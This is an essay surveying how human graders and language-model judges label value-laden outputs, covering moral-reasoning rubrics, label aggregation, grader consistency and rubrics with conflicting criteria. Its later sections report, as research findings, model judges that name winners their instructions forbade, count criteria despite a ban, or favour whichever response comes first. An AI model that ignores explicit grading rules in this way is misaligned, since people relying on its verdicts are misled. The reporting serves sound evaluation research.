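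*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) measures one part of this, disclosure. Its models recommended one of two actions in clinical cases where values conflicted, and a classifier tagged which of four values each sentence of their explanations discussed. The models averaged 0.86 on a measure of whether explanations covered values favouring both actions, but only 0.61 on a measure of how evenly they covered the two sides. This suggests that the models wrote more about the values behind their own choice, which may not be a fault, since someone who recommends an action has to argue for it. The classifier can detect whether an explanation discusses a value, but not whether the model considered that value in reaching its recommendation.

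### Grading moral reasoning by its steps

In *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) grade a model's reasoning in more detail, using 1,000 moral dilemmas and 23,018 criteria. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote the criteria, and a second expert reviewed each rubric. The criteria cover whether the reasoning identifies the relevant considerations, proceeds clearly, explains how the considerations bear on one another, helps the person decide, and avoids harmful or illegal advice. Each has a weight from +3, for something a response must do, to −3, for something that makes it harmful or invalidates its reasoning. A response that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 100, and one that does the reverse scores 0.

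In one dilemma, the leader of a Himalayan expedition must decide whether to push on for the sake of medical research or turn back because Alex, the strongest climber, shows early signs of altitude sickness. Whichever option it chooses, a response earns 3 points for stating a clear conclusion and 3 for explaining how the reasoning justifies it. It earns another 3 for explaining that turning back could jeopardise a treatment that would save lives, and loses 3 for claiming that one option is universally correct. The rubric therefore gives credit for support and disclosure without naming a correct choice. For some dilemmas, the experts could specify a definite answer, for instance where all reasonable arguments lead to the same one.

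Chiu and colleagues mainly graded thinking traces, the intermediate reasoning a model produces before its final answer. Another model judged whether each trace met each criterion. On average, the traces of 14 models from 2025 satisfied 81 percent of the criteria on harmful advice, but only 48 percent of those on weighing considerations against one another. These averages come from the model-by-model results; the paper's discussion gives lower figures. Small differences between models mean little because the judge was far from perfect. In its worst category, it scored about 76 out of 100 against a human expert on F1, a measure that penalises both missed criteria and false matches.

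A companion set of 150 examples tests the reasoning under a given moral theory needed for claims such as "wrong on view V". The models averaged about 65 percent on Kantian and utilitarian reasoning, but 58 percent on Aristotelian virtue ethics and 57 percent on David Gauthier's contractarianism, which bases morality on agreement. A model may therefore describe one theory's implications accurately but be less reliable about another's.

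Kierans and colleagues doubt that meeting such criteria shows good moral reasoning. A model can get credit for listing a consideration it never uses and lose credit for using one it doesn't mention. They also criticise a second, length-corrected version of the score because it encourages short responses that satisfy the rubric but reveal little reasoning. They recommend grading a model's deliberation separately from its decision, which corresponds to storing warrant and correctness as separate entries.

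### Do the criteria bring in their own standards?

Someone who rejects a fixed label for the verdict may suspect that process grading only moves the value judgment into the criteria, and the expedition rubric partly supports this suspicion. The rubric penalises the categorical claim that a leader must always put a sick climber first, but an assessor who believes that claim may think a good answer should make it. The rubric also deducts 3 points for recommending that the group leave Alex behind with a colleague, which penalises a course of action rather than a flaw in reasoning. The first penalty accounts for only 3 of the rubric's 51 points of weight, so it would not ruin an otherwise good response, but it reflects a standard that some assessors reject.

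Chiu and colleagues tried to limit this problem by telling reviewers to remove criteria that rely on claims a substantial portion of moral philosophers disagree with. Under this rule, whether a claim counts as controversial depends on philosophers' views, and more than four fifths of the benchmark's experts came from the United States, Britain or Canada.

They also tested whether the rubrics favour one side. For 30 dilemmas, one group of experts wrote high-quality arguments for a randomly chosen conclusion, and another group argued for the opposite one. The groups' average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the averages would be close even if every rubric favoured one of its two options, because random assignment would give each group the favoured option in about half of the dilemmas. A better test would compare the two options within each dilemma,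 using several arguments for each.

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) shows how much the wording of criteria can affect scores. The benchmark's instructions require criteria that most good responses could meet and that aren't tied to a single line of argument. Zhu and Lazar had one model check 11,450 criteria against this requirement and rewrite those that failed, and had a second model review the changes. They changed 44 percent of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

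Some of that rise was to be expected, since more general criteria are easier to meet. The two models that rewrote the rubrics were also among the 13, though they gained about as much as the others. But the average gain of 18 points was larger than the original 12-point gap between the best and worst models. A low score on the original rubrics may therefore mean only that a model reasoned well in a way the rubric's author hadn't written down. Zhu and Lazar also point out that nobody had compared the models with humans on the same analysis task, so it is unclear whether 60 percent is a poor result or about what a human would score.

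The objection is therefore right that graders can't assess warrant without standards, but people may still disagree less about warrant than about verdicts. Ben can accept that a good answer to the daughter should mention her father's claim on her, even though he thinks honesty matters more. To measure this agreement, a team can have its ten graders mark the 30 contested replies again, this time for support and disclosure. If all ten agree on 27 of them, each of those 27 can have one warrant label that serves the holders of both standards. If the graders again split six to four on most replies, the criteria probably contain the original dispute, and the team should record whose standard each warrant label follows.

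## Telling a grader's error from a different standard

Teams often look for careless graders by checking who disagrees most with everyone else, but this check can't distinguish a careless grader from one who carefully applies a standard that most colleagues don't share. In the pool of ten, it would pick out the four who hold Ana's original standard, because the other six outvote them on 30 of the 100 replies.

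### The Dawid–Skene model

According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene designed their 1979 model to infer patients' true responses from recorded answers. Researchers still use it. For example, *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used it to combine the labels that two language models gave to code comments.

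The model assumes that every item has one true label, which nobody observes. Each grader has a table of error rates, known as a confusion matrix, which gives the probability that she enters each label for each possible true label. Given the true label, graders err independently of one another. From these assumptions, Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, derive the probability that an item's true label is *k*:

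P(true label is *k*, given all the labels) ∝ d(*k*) × A₁(ℓ₁, *k*) × A₂(ℓ₂, *k*) × … × A_M(ℓ_M, *k*)

Here d(*k*) is the share of items whose true label is *k*, and A₁(ℓ₁, *k*) is the probability that grader 1 enters the label she did if the true label is *k*. The same goes for each of the M graders. Since nobody knows the true labels or the error rates, the calculation alternates between them:

1. Guess the true labels, for instance by majority vote.
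2. Estimate each grader's error rates by comparing her labels with the guesses.
3. Use those error rates in the formula to guess the true labels again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

Suppose Ana's standard is simply stricter than Ben's, so on all 30 contested replies his standard gives "respectful" and hers gives "not respectful". As before, 80 of the 100 replies are respectful by Ben's standard. If every grader applies their standard correctly, the majority vote labels the contested replies "respectful". Step 2 then assigns Ben's group an error rate of zero and each member of Ana's group an error rate of 30 percent. All of the errors counted against Ana's group fall on the 80 replies labeled "respectful", where each member's error rate is 37.5 percent. The calculation stops after step 3, which changes no labels because the six graders in Ben's group, who now appear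 to make no errors, all chose "respectful" for the contested replies.

If the team starts from the labels of Ana's group instead, the calculation settles on the opposite answer, that Ben's group is wrong on 30 percent. The GitHub study started from 400 human labels, which is sensible when those labels record facts. When outputs are value-laden, the choice of who supplies the starting labels may determine which standard the model uses as the truth.

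The estimated error rates also affect how later replies are labeled. Suppose every grader slips on 5 percent of replies. All four members of Ana's group mark a new reply "not respectful", and one member of Ben's group marks it "respectful". The model estimates that Ana's group marks 38.75 percent of "truly" respectful replies "not respectful". The odds that this one is respectful are therefore 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.3875⁴ to 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴, or about 2.1 to 1, so one grader from Ben's group outweighs four equally careful graders from Ana's.

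The team can check the original labels for signs that graders' errors aren't independent. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) assumes in its model that they are, and that each grader's behaviour is constant. If Ana's group had made its supposed errors independently, we would expect all four to be wrong together on only one or two of the 80 replies (0.375⁴ × 80 ≈ 1.6). They were wrong together on 30. The four must therefore share something, which could be a standard, a habit or a bad training session.

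Ibrahim and colleagues note that a well-defined true label may not exist for tasks such as sentiment analysis or judging art. Sirotkina recommends methods like Dawid–Skene for factual coding, but warns that on evaluative tasks these methods favour whichever group dominates the pool. She also warns against the opposite mistake of keeping every label and treating noise as a perspective. To avoid both mistakes, a team needs a way to tell noise from a different standard.

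### Grading the same replies twice

One way to tell an error from a different standard is to have every grader label the 100 replies again a few weeks later, without seeing their earlier labels. Suppose that nobody's standard changes in the meantime and that each grader independently makes mistakes on 5 percent of replies.

Two labels given by the same standard match if neither is a slip or if both are. This happens with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Ana should therefore match her own earlier labels, and those of others in her group, 90.5 percent of the time. On a contested reply, her label matches one from Ben's group only if exactly one of the two is a slip, which has probability 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095. Over all 100 replies, she matches Ben's group 66.2 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.905 + 0.3 × 0.095 = 0.662).

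Unlike Ana, Finn shares Ben's standard, but he works so carelessly that he mislabels 32 percent of replies. Measured against Ben's standard, Ana has the same error rate, since her labels differ from it on 5 percent of the 70 uncontested replies and 95 percent of the 30 contested ones.

| Grader | "Errors" by Ben's standard | Matches Ben's group | Matches own earlier labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 32% | 66.2% | 90.5% |
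| Finn | 32% | 66.2% | 56.5% |

Ana and Finn would get the same reliability score if they were measured against Ben's standard. Having each of them label some replies twice would show how they differ, and the team may not need to repeat the whole set. On 50 repeated replies, Ana would match her first label about 45 times and Finn about 28.

Reversing the calculation gives the share of contested replies. If *a* is how often graders match themselves and *c* is how often members of different groups match each other, that share is (*a* − *c*) / (2*a* − 1), which here is 0.243 / 0.81, or 30 percent.

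Ana's pattern can have other causes. She might remember her earlier labels and repeat them, which would make her look more consistent than she is. The team should suspect this if she matches herself much more often than she matches anyone else in her group. A longer gap between labeling rounds makes remembering less likely but gives her standard more time to change. She might also make the same mistake twice, for instance if a long reply has an insult in its last paragraph and she skims the ending both times.

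A stable misreading of the instructions is harder to detect. Suppose a trainer mistakenly told Ana's group that "respectful" means "deferential". The four would then be as consistent, with themselves and with one another, as if they valued deference. The fault may also lie in the guidelines. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (Rair, Goupil et al., 2026) tested an expert-designed scheme for sorting sentences from commercial documents by the kind of benefit they claim. The scheme called for a single label, but nearly half of the sentences that fit at least one category fit more than one. Graders who must choose between overlapping categories may each settle into a habit, and those habits can look like different standards. Repeating the task won't reveal any of this, so the team should ask graders to explain the guideline in their own words. A grader who misread it will usually accept the correction,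 while one with a different standard may understand it perfectly and still disagree with it.

### How often people agree with themselves

*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) uses the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff's distinction between stability (a grader's agreement with herself over time), reproducibility (agreement between graders), and accuracy (agreement with a given standard). Low stability harms reproducibility and accuracy, but high stability doesn't guarantee either, as Ana's labels illustrate.

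The best recent evidence on moral choices comes from Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as number of dependent children, years of life to be gained, and past drinking. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, in shuffled order. The 404 people included in the analysis completed three to five sessions within about two weeks. Depending on the comparison, an average of 6 to 20 percent of answers differed from the participant's usual answer. If these departures were independent, two answers from the same person would differ 11 to 32 percent of the time. In an earlier study with ten sessions, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), the comparable figure for controversial cases was 10 to 18 percent.

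It is therefore optimistic to assume that graders slip on only 5 percent of replies. The rate also varies, since Keswani and colleagues found that people were less stable when a comparison involved more trade-offs. Suppose graders contradict themselves a quarter of the time, as in the study that Xu and Jurgens cite. Ana would then match herself on 75 percent of replies and Ben's group on 60 percent. The gap would shrink from 24 points to 15, and the team would need more repeated replies to be sure it is real.

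Keswani and colleagues also looked for real changes of mind, as distinct from random slips. They fitted a simple statistical model to each participant's 60 choices in a session, then checked how often the models from different sessions made the same predictions. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew. Random slips alone would make sessions equally different however far apart they were, so at least some participants had probably changed how they decided. Some came to rely on fewer features of the patients. But someone who stops considering whether a patient has dependent children may have concluded that it shouldn't affect the decision, or may be tired of reading long descriptions.

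People who grade model outputs can also agree more with their own earlier ratings than with other graders. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), graders compared pairs of model responses on a five-point scale and later saw some pairs again with the order reversed. Their ratings of the repeated pairs changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average, while correlations between graders ranged from 0.45 for meaning to 0.69 for form. These results fit the pattern of stable differences between graders, but they don't show how large those differences are, because an average change and a correlation aren't directly comparable.

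Experts need the repeat test too. In *All that Glitters*, Hardy (2025) analysed very unreliable expert ratings of classroom teaching and found that standard metrics could hide the poor quality of both the labels and the models tested against them.

### Asking graders to judge their own reasons

Having a grader label the same item twice shows whether she is consistent, but not whether she had a good reason either time. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues collected graders' reasons for their labels and had graders check them. The task was natural language inference, in which a grader reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. This is a judgment about meaning rather than value, so the results may not carry over to grades for how respectful an output is.

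Four graders with training in computational linguistics labelled 500 sentence pairs. They could choose more than one label per pair and wrote a one-sentence reason for each, giving 1,933 labels with reasons. At least a month later, the same four saw all the labels and reasons for each pair, including their own, without names, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label for a pair as an error if none of the graders who had given it still endorsed their own reason.

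Some of the errors were obvious slips. For a pair of sentences about Jesuit missionaries in Asia, one grader had written that both sentences suggest the speaker doesn't understand, although neither mentions a speaker. All four graders rejected this reason, including its author. A less clear case involved newspaper preprints. The first sentence said they might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second said they can cost as much as $5. One grader had called this a contradiction and later rejected his own reason, but two colleagues accepted it. "Contradiction" was an error here by the study's definition, even though half the graders found it reasonable.

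A month later, graders endorsed 1,712 of their own 1,933 reasons, or 89 percent. Removing the rejected ones raised agreement between graders from 0.35 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Sentence pairs still had an average of 1.5 different labels each. Mistakes therefore accounted for some of the disagreement, but graders still endorsed many conflicting labels.

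The reasons also made errors easier to find. Weber-Genzel and colleagues used several methods to rank the labels by how likely they were to be errors, then checked the top 100 on each list. A random list would contain about 15 errors. GPT-4, which was given the reasons, found 46, and a ranking based on the other graders' judgments found 47. Automatic methods that used only the labels found at most 24. GPT-4 has since been superseded, but the comparison still suggests that teams should collect reasons along with labels.

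Under the study's definition, Ana's old label would count as an error. A year after grading the reply, she would reject her reason for the label, but because her standard has changed: she no longer thinks that the reason supports "not respectful". Graders in the study also read their colleagues' reasons before judging their own, so some may have been persuaded by a good argument rather than noticed a mistake. A team grading for respect should therefore ask both whether the reason makes sense to the grader now and whether it made sense by the standard she used then.

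### Does a task behave as if it had one truth?

*VariErr NLI* contains enough repeated judgments for a statistical test. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* divides the sources of a wrong label into the difficulty of the item, the grader's lasting tendencies, and temporary circumstances such as tiredness. It also adds a term for stable differences in which label graders consider right. The model gives contrasting results when fitted with a single truth per item and with a separate truth per grader.

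If each item is assumed to have one true label, an error is any label other than the one whose reasons graders endorsed most often. By this definition, errors depended more on the item (standard deviation 0.74 on the model's scale) than on the grader (0.30). The odds of an error were about nine times higher for ambiguous items. That figure is partly circular, because an item counts as ambiguous when graders endorsed reasons for more than one label, and any label other than the most endorsed one counts as an error. The analysis also found a small effect of circumstances, but it had no true repeat labels and instead treated two definitions of error as two occasions.

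If each grader has a separate truth, an error is a label whose reason the grader later rejected. Under this definition, errors depended very little on the item (0.05) and heavily on the grader (1.19). Ambiguity lowered the odds of an error by about a third, which suggests that graders were comfortable with their own answers to ambiguous items.

The test for one truth or several uses all the second-round judgments to estimate how much a judge's chance of endorsing a label depends on the item, the grader who gave the label, the judge, and the pairing of grader and judge. If there is one truth, the item should matter far more than anything else. If there are several, the grader and the pairing should matter far more than the item, because people who think alike will endorse one another's labels.

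| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Who is judging | 1.16 |
| Item | 0.94 |
| Pairing of grader and judge | 0.23 |
| Who gave the label | 0.02 |

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* concludes that the task fits individual truths better than a single truth, but the result is mixed by the test's own criteria. The item matters about four times as much as the pairing, which doesn't fit individual truths. The judge matters even more, which doesn't fit a single truth, though this may just mean that some people are stricter about what counts as a good reason. The pairing effect is also hard to interpret because in 4 of the 16 pairings the graders were judging their own labels, and people may go easy on their own work. The paper describes the test as evidence rather than proof, since two graders can also agree because they learned the same shortcut.

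The test can also mislead when graders hold different standards. Suppose the ten graders in the running example each judge everyone's labels, including their own, and endorse those that match their own view. With a 5 percent slip rate, they endorse about 90 percent of the labels on the 70 uncontested replies, but only about 52 percent on the 30 contested ones. This produces a large item effect, which is supposed to indicate a single truth. Yet the contested replies aren't difficult, and the two groups of graders differ systematically only in their standards. A team should therefore also check who endorses whom on the items with low endorsement rates. If the same six graders consistently endorse one another, and so do the other four, the item effect is no reason to assume a single truth.

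### What happens when graders relabel

In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), 25 graders (psychologists, communication experts, teachers, parents and adolescents) looked for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in dialogues. Each graded 30 texts, then about 175 others over two weeks, and then the first 30 again from scratch. On average, they kept 65 percent of their original labels for a technique. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.44 between a grader's first and second labels, compared with about 0.32 between different graders. Experts were more consistent with themselves (0.51) than non-experts (0.39).

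Markiewicz and colleagues interpret many of the changes as learning. Graders worked faster in the second round, felt more certain and wrote more detailed comments. Some label changes also support this reading, such as replacing the broad category "liking" with the more specific "labeling". A language model given 30 example texts predicted the labels of the middle round slightly better when the examples came from the second round (0.536 against 0.521 on a measure of overlap). But the same graders had produced those middle labels after their first round and a question session, so the result may show only that their later work was more consistent, not more correct. In interviews, graders couldn't fully explain some of the changes they had noticed.

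When graders relabel the same items, their new labels can agree more with each other's than with their own earlier ones. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two graders rescored a set of texts for subjectivity. Their first scores had barely correlated with each other, but their second scores correlated at 0.68, more strongly than either grader's first and second scores. The graders may have come to understand the scale in the same way. However, the researchers had chosen some of the texts because the original scores were far apart. Extreme disagreements are partly due to chance, so they tend to shrink on a second attempt even if the graders understand the scale no differently.

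The timing of disagreements can also mislead. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports almost perfect agreement (0.98 on Cohen's kappa, another chance-corrected measure) on tweets that all graders labelled within the same minute, and agreement 33 points lower on tweets they labelled more than a day apart. Drifting standards could explain the drop, but so could tiredness or haste, because the longer gaps came mostly from later batches, when the graders were under academic pressure.

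Discussion can also influence labels. Weber-Genzel and colleagues describe the conventional procedure, in which graders explain their labels to one another and agree on one, and any label that had to change counts as an error. This makes sense for facts. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), two reviewers coded what software agents had done in 32 recorded sessions, such as whether an agent had looked at the relevant part of the screen before editing. Adjudicating their 110 differences changed only 17 of the first reviewer's labels. Someone can check a recording to see which reviewer was right. Ana's and Ben's groups have no such recording when they meet, so a changed label may show only who argued more forcefully or had more people on their side. Weber-Genzel and colleagues withheld names to reduce the group's influence.

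### Slip, new standard or pressure

Suppose Ana's group and Ben's group discuss their labels before Ana has changed her standard, and Ana revises some of her labels during the meeting. She may be correcting slips, she may have adopted Ben's standard, or she may be giving in because six colleagues disagree with her and everyone wants the meeting to end. To help distinguish these, the team can look at which labels she changed, then ask her to grade the same replies privately a month later.

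| What happened | Labels she changes | Private grading a month later | What to do with the old label |
|---|---|---|---|
| She corrected slips | About 5, scattered over all 100 replies | Mostly confirms the changes | Delete it from the gold labels |
| She adopted Ben's standard | Most of the 30 contested replies | Mostly confirms the changes | Keep it, with its date and standard |
| She yielded to pressure | Contested replies that colleagues challenged | Mostly returns to her old labels | Keep it as her label |

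Only a slip justifies deleting the old label, because it never reflected Ana's standard. Even then, the team should keep a copy in a log so it can estimate how often graders slip. If Ana adopted a new standard, the old label still accurately records her previous one. If she yielded, the new label is the unreliable one. The team can store it as the meeting's decision, but shouldn't present it as Ana's judgment. If she goes back to her old labels, that doesn't prove she yielded. She may have remembered them, or found Ben's arguments convincing only briefly, so the team should also ask her why she went back.

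A year later, Ana has adopted Ben's standard. If she regrades all 100 replies, she will match her old labels only 66.2 percent of the time. A team that looked at this figure alone would conclude that she makes mistakes on about 22 percent of replies. If she graded them again a month later, she would match her recent labels 90.5 percent of the time, and the team could see that she makes mistakes far less often than that.

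Ana's new labels differ from her old ones on about 34 replies. About 27 of these are contested replies where the labels differ because her standard changed, and the old labels should stay in the record. The other seven or so are uncontested replies where one of her two labels is a mistake. In about half of those, the mistake is in the new label, so automatically replacing old labels with new ones would introduce about as many errors as it removed. Ana should reread these replies and decide which label is wrong before the team deletes either.

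## How a written rubric fixes the standard, and where it does not

The team could more easily tell slips from differing standards if all ten graders applied the same standard. It could write a rubric, a set of criteria for grading outputs, and ask Ana's and Ben's groups to follow it even where they disagree with it.

### Surveying opinions or applying a policy

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, named two ways of instructing graders. Descriptive annotation asks graders for their own view, so the labels work like a survey. Prescriptive annotation asks them to apply one view, stated in written guidelines. A researcher studying how people differ over hate speech needs descriptive labels, while an engineer enforcing a platform's content policy needs prescriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues complained that most datasets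 fell between the two, so they neither captured a range of opinion in a usable form nor applied one policy consistently.

To illustrate the contrast, they randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, and each group labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Only the instructions differed. Fleiss' kappa, like Cohen's, corrects for agreement by chance.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
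|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Say whether it meets the criteria for hate speech, given a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Say whether it meets the criteria for hate speech, given detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Asking about "criteria" made a difference only when the guidelines were detailed. The group with only a short definition also disagreed about much the same posts as the group giving personal opinions, which suggests that its members used their own standards. A team that gives Ana and Ben a one-line definition of "respectful" should therefore expect their personal views. High agreement doesn't show that the guidelines describe hate speech correctly, since 20 people can apply a bad definition consistently.

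Under descriptive instructions, disagreement between graders may be what the team wanted to learn about, or it may be a mistake. But under prescriptive instructions it is always a problem to fix, because either someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were unclear. Röttger and colleagues admit that no guidelines cover every case. Even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation, and graders have to use their own judgment in cases the guidelines don't cover.

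### What a prescriptive label claims

Under the team's rubric R, a reply is respectful if it is truthful and warns the user how her relative may feel. The reply to the daughter meets both conditions, so Ana enters "respectful" as instructed, though she still holds her original standard. Her label means "respectful by rubric R". Every assessor can accept it as correct, including one who thinks R sets far too low a standard for how a child should treat a parent. If Ana had overlooked the warning and entered "not respectful", every assessor could call that a mistake.

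This label is fixed, and the team can use it without settling whether R is right. Indexical contextualists similarly read an ordinary grade as a claim about a standard, but for them the standard is the grader's own. Here it comes from a document, which doesn't change when Ana changes her mind. If somebody later showed that R misdescribes respect, the labels would still be correct as labels about R, though people might stop caring about them. The dispute returns when a developer drops the reference to R and announces that 95 percent of the model's replies are respectful. That claim also assumes that whatever meets R is respectful, which Ana rejects.

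A label about R is only as definite as the record of which R the graders used. *PReMISE* (2026) treats reusable rubrics, including developers' published documents on how their models should behave, as specifications for automated judges. If a developer edits the rubric but keeps the same judge, the judge's scores measure something different. Scores from the same judge under two versions of R are therefore not comparable, even if both are called "respectfulness".

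*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that projects usually also lose a more detailed link, because graders don't record which guideline they relied on for each item. It proposes storing those guidelines with each label. If the team later deletes R's requirement of a warning, it can find every reply that failed for lack of one and regrade only those. Adding a requirement takes more work, since any reply that used to pass might now fail.

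### When criteria conflict

Rubric R gives a clear answer because a response must meet both conditions. Many rubrics instead list criteria for comparing responses but don't explain what to do when each response is better on some of them. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* illustrates the problem with the question "How can I get to campus?" Response A suggests walking or taking the bus, noting that walking is free and the bus is faster for longer trips. Response B recommends one option in a few words. A response scores 1 for each criterion it passes.

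| Criterion | A | B | Difference | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers two ways to travel | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Says something about cost | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Settles on a single option | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Stays within 12 words | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Under the first weighting, A scores 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.70 and B scores 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30. The second weighting reverses the result, with 0.30 for A and 0.70 for B. The rubric permits both weightings, so it does not determine which response wins.

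The general test uses the range of possible score differences. Let *x*ₖ be the difference between A and B on criterion *k*, let *w*ₖ be the weight of that criterion, and let W be the set of weightings that the rubric permits, each adding up to 1. The range runs

from min (*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …) to max (*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …), taken over every weighting in W.

The rubric supports A if the whole range lies above zero, because every permitted weighting then favours A. It supports B if the whole range lies below zero, and neither otherwise. In the travel example, the two weightings give 0.70 − 0.30 = +0.40 and 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40, so the range includes zero and the rubric supports neither. If the rubric's author required the first two criteria to weigh at least 0.30 each, A would score at least 0.60 and win by at least 0.20 under every remaining weighting.

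Even if people naturally read an unweighted list as giving each item equal weight, the result depends on how the rubric's author divided up the criteria. In the example, equal weights give a tie at 0.50 each. If the author merges the first two criteria into one, A passes one criterion out of three and B passes two, so B wins although neither response has changed. Someone who uses equal weights has therefore added a premise about what matters, and should state it.

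The same gap can bring back Ana and Ben's original dispute. Suppose a rubric for respect has two criteria, that a reply tells the daughter to be honest and that it takes her father's claim on her seriously. One reply meets only the first criterion. Another, which suggests inventing a work trip but making it up to him with a long visit, meets only the second. Ben gives honesty a weight of 0.6 and picks the first reply, while Ana gives it 0.4 and picks the second. Both have followed the rubric, and the dataset will record both verdicts as "better by the rubric", even though each verdict also depends on the grader's weights.

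### Judges that pick a winner anyway

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* uses the term "silent value completion" for cases where a judge declares a winner that the rubric doesn't support, without stating the premise it added. The term describes the verdict, not what happens inside the model. To measure how often this happens, the researchers built TradeoffBench, a set of simple tasks with responses that a program can check against five criteria: correctness, completeness, format, brevity and use of a required word. In one pair, both responses correctly say that 66 is larger than 11, but one leaves out a required supporting fact and the other exceeds the word limit.

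In the main test, six open-weight models with reasoning disabled received only a list of which response had won each criterion. The instructions told them to name a response the winner only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and banned added weights, priorities and majority voting. All six models answered correctly on the 2,566 pairs with a clear winner and the 289 with identical scores. On the 1,345 pairs where the criteria conflicted, they still picked unsupported winners, at rates from 9 percent for Mistral-Small-24B to 81 percent for GLM-4-9B.

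Some of those verdicts seem to reflect the order of presentation rather than a value. When the researchers swapped the two responses, GLM-4-9B picked whichever came first in both orders on 766 pairs, which accounts for much of its 81 percent. Across the six models, 577 choices favoured the same response in both orders. All of them went to the response that had won more criteria, which fits the majority rule that the instructions had banned.

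Reasoning almost eliminated the violations. With reasoning enabled, three models, two of them from the original six, judged every possible combination of results on five criteria and broke the rule twice in 9,720 judgments on conflicts. One model overlooked a criterion, and the other violation occurred when a model acknowledged a four-to-one conflict but still chose the option favored by four criteria. A team that wants a judge to withhold a verdict when the rubric doesn't provide one can therefore use a suitable model and an explicit rule.

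Without such a rule, even a stronger judge often named a winner. The researchers gave GPT-6.1-sol, a hosted frontier model, the full text of 200 conflicting pairs in both orders. With the explicit rule, it withheld a winner all 400 times. When the instructions left the trade-off open, it named a winner 176 times, and in 119 of those cases (29.8 percent of the 400) it didn't state the premise behind its choice. It rarely named a winner when each response had won one criterion (8 of 148 cases), but nearly always did when one response led by four criteria to one (23 of 24), which again suggests that it was counting criteria.

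These 119 verdicts are less serious than the earlier violations, because the judge was free to choose a winner and was allowed, but not required, to explain its choice. Some users would also accept the premise that the response meeting more criteria should win. But when a verdict matches a human label, the match may come from a shared habit of counting criteria rather than from the rubric.

### Whose scores go into the rule

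A rule for combining criteria doesn't determine how well a response meets each one. The researchers had GPT-6.1-sol compare 23 pairs of real model replies from MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judge each pair overall and on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. They chose pairs on which all four people saw the same conflict among the criteria. Even with the explicit rule, the judge named a winner in 16 of its 45 valid answers. It followed the rule every time, but in those 16 answers it had scored the criteria differently from the four people and its scores didn't conflict.

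People differ from one another in the same way. In the main MultiPref experiment, the researchers applied the rule mechanically, without the language model, first to a rater's own scores on the three criteria and then to the average of the other three raters' scores. They compared each result with the original rater's overall preference, using the 2,707 judgments where both versions produced a winner and the rater had a clear preference.

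The rule contradicted the rater's judgment 16 times (0.6 percent) when it used her own scores and 780 times (28.8 percent) when it used her peers' average scores. Using one randomly ordered peer's scores instead of the average gave almost the same result on a smaller set of 2,175 judgments (29.9 percent, against 0.6 percent with the rater's own), so averaging did not cause the gap. A few eccentric raters did not cause it either, since own scores did better for 73 of the 80 raters and equally well for the other seven.

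The criteria, the rule and the person whose preference counted stayed the same, and only the source of the criterion scores changed. "Better on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness under this rule" is therefore not a fixed label unless the team adds whose scores it used or defines the criteria closely enough that people score them alike. A team also can't work out the grade Carla would give by applying a rule she accepts to other people's criterion scores, because the result would often be wrong even if she agreed with every word of the rubric.

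There are two reasons to be cautious about the size of the gap. A rater may decide which reply she prefers and then score the criteria to fit, which would make the 0.6 percent too low. Some of her peers' scores will also be mistakes, and the experiment had no repeat scoring to separate mistakes from differences in standards. The 28.8 percent therefore measures how poorly peers' scores substitute for a rater's own, and differences in values may explain only part of it.

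### Declaring a trade-off in advance

A team that needs a winner in more comparisons can narrow the range of permitted weightings and report that it did so. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* tested this on 30,425 comparisons from HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compare models on four criteria and name an overall winner. The criteria are task performance; communication style; interaction; and trust, ethics and safety. Requiring the winner to be no worse on any criterion settled 78.0 percent of the comparisons.

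The researchers then required each criterion to weigh between 0.20 and 0.40. When three criteria favour a response and one with weight *w* opposes it, the score difference is (1 − *w*) − *w* = 1 − 2*w*. Since *w* can't exceed 0.40, the difference is at least 0.20, so the response favoured by three criteria now wins under every permitted weighting. This settled 756 more comparisons and raised the share settled to 80.5 percent. The new verdicts contradicted 3.9 percent of people's clear overall preferences, compared with 0.9 percent for the verdicts that needed no trade-off.

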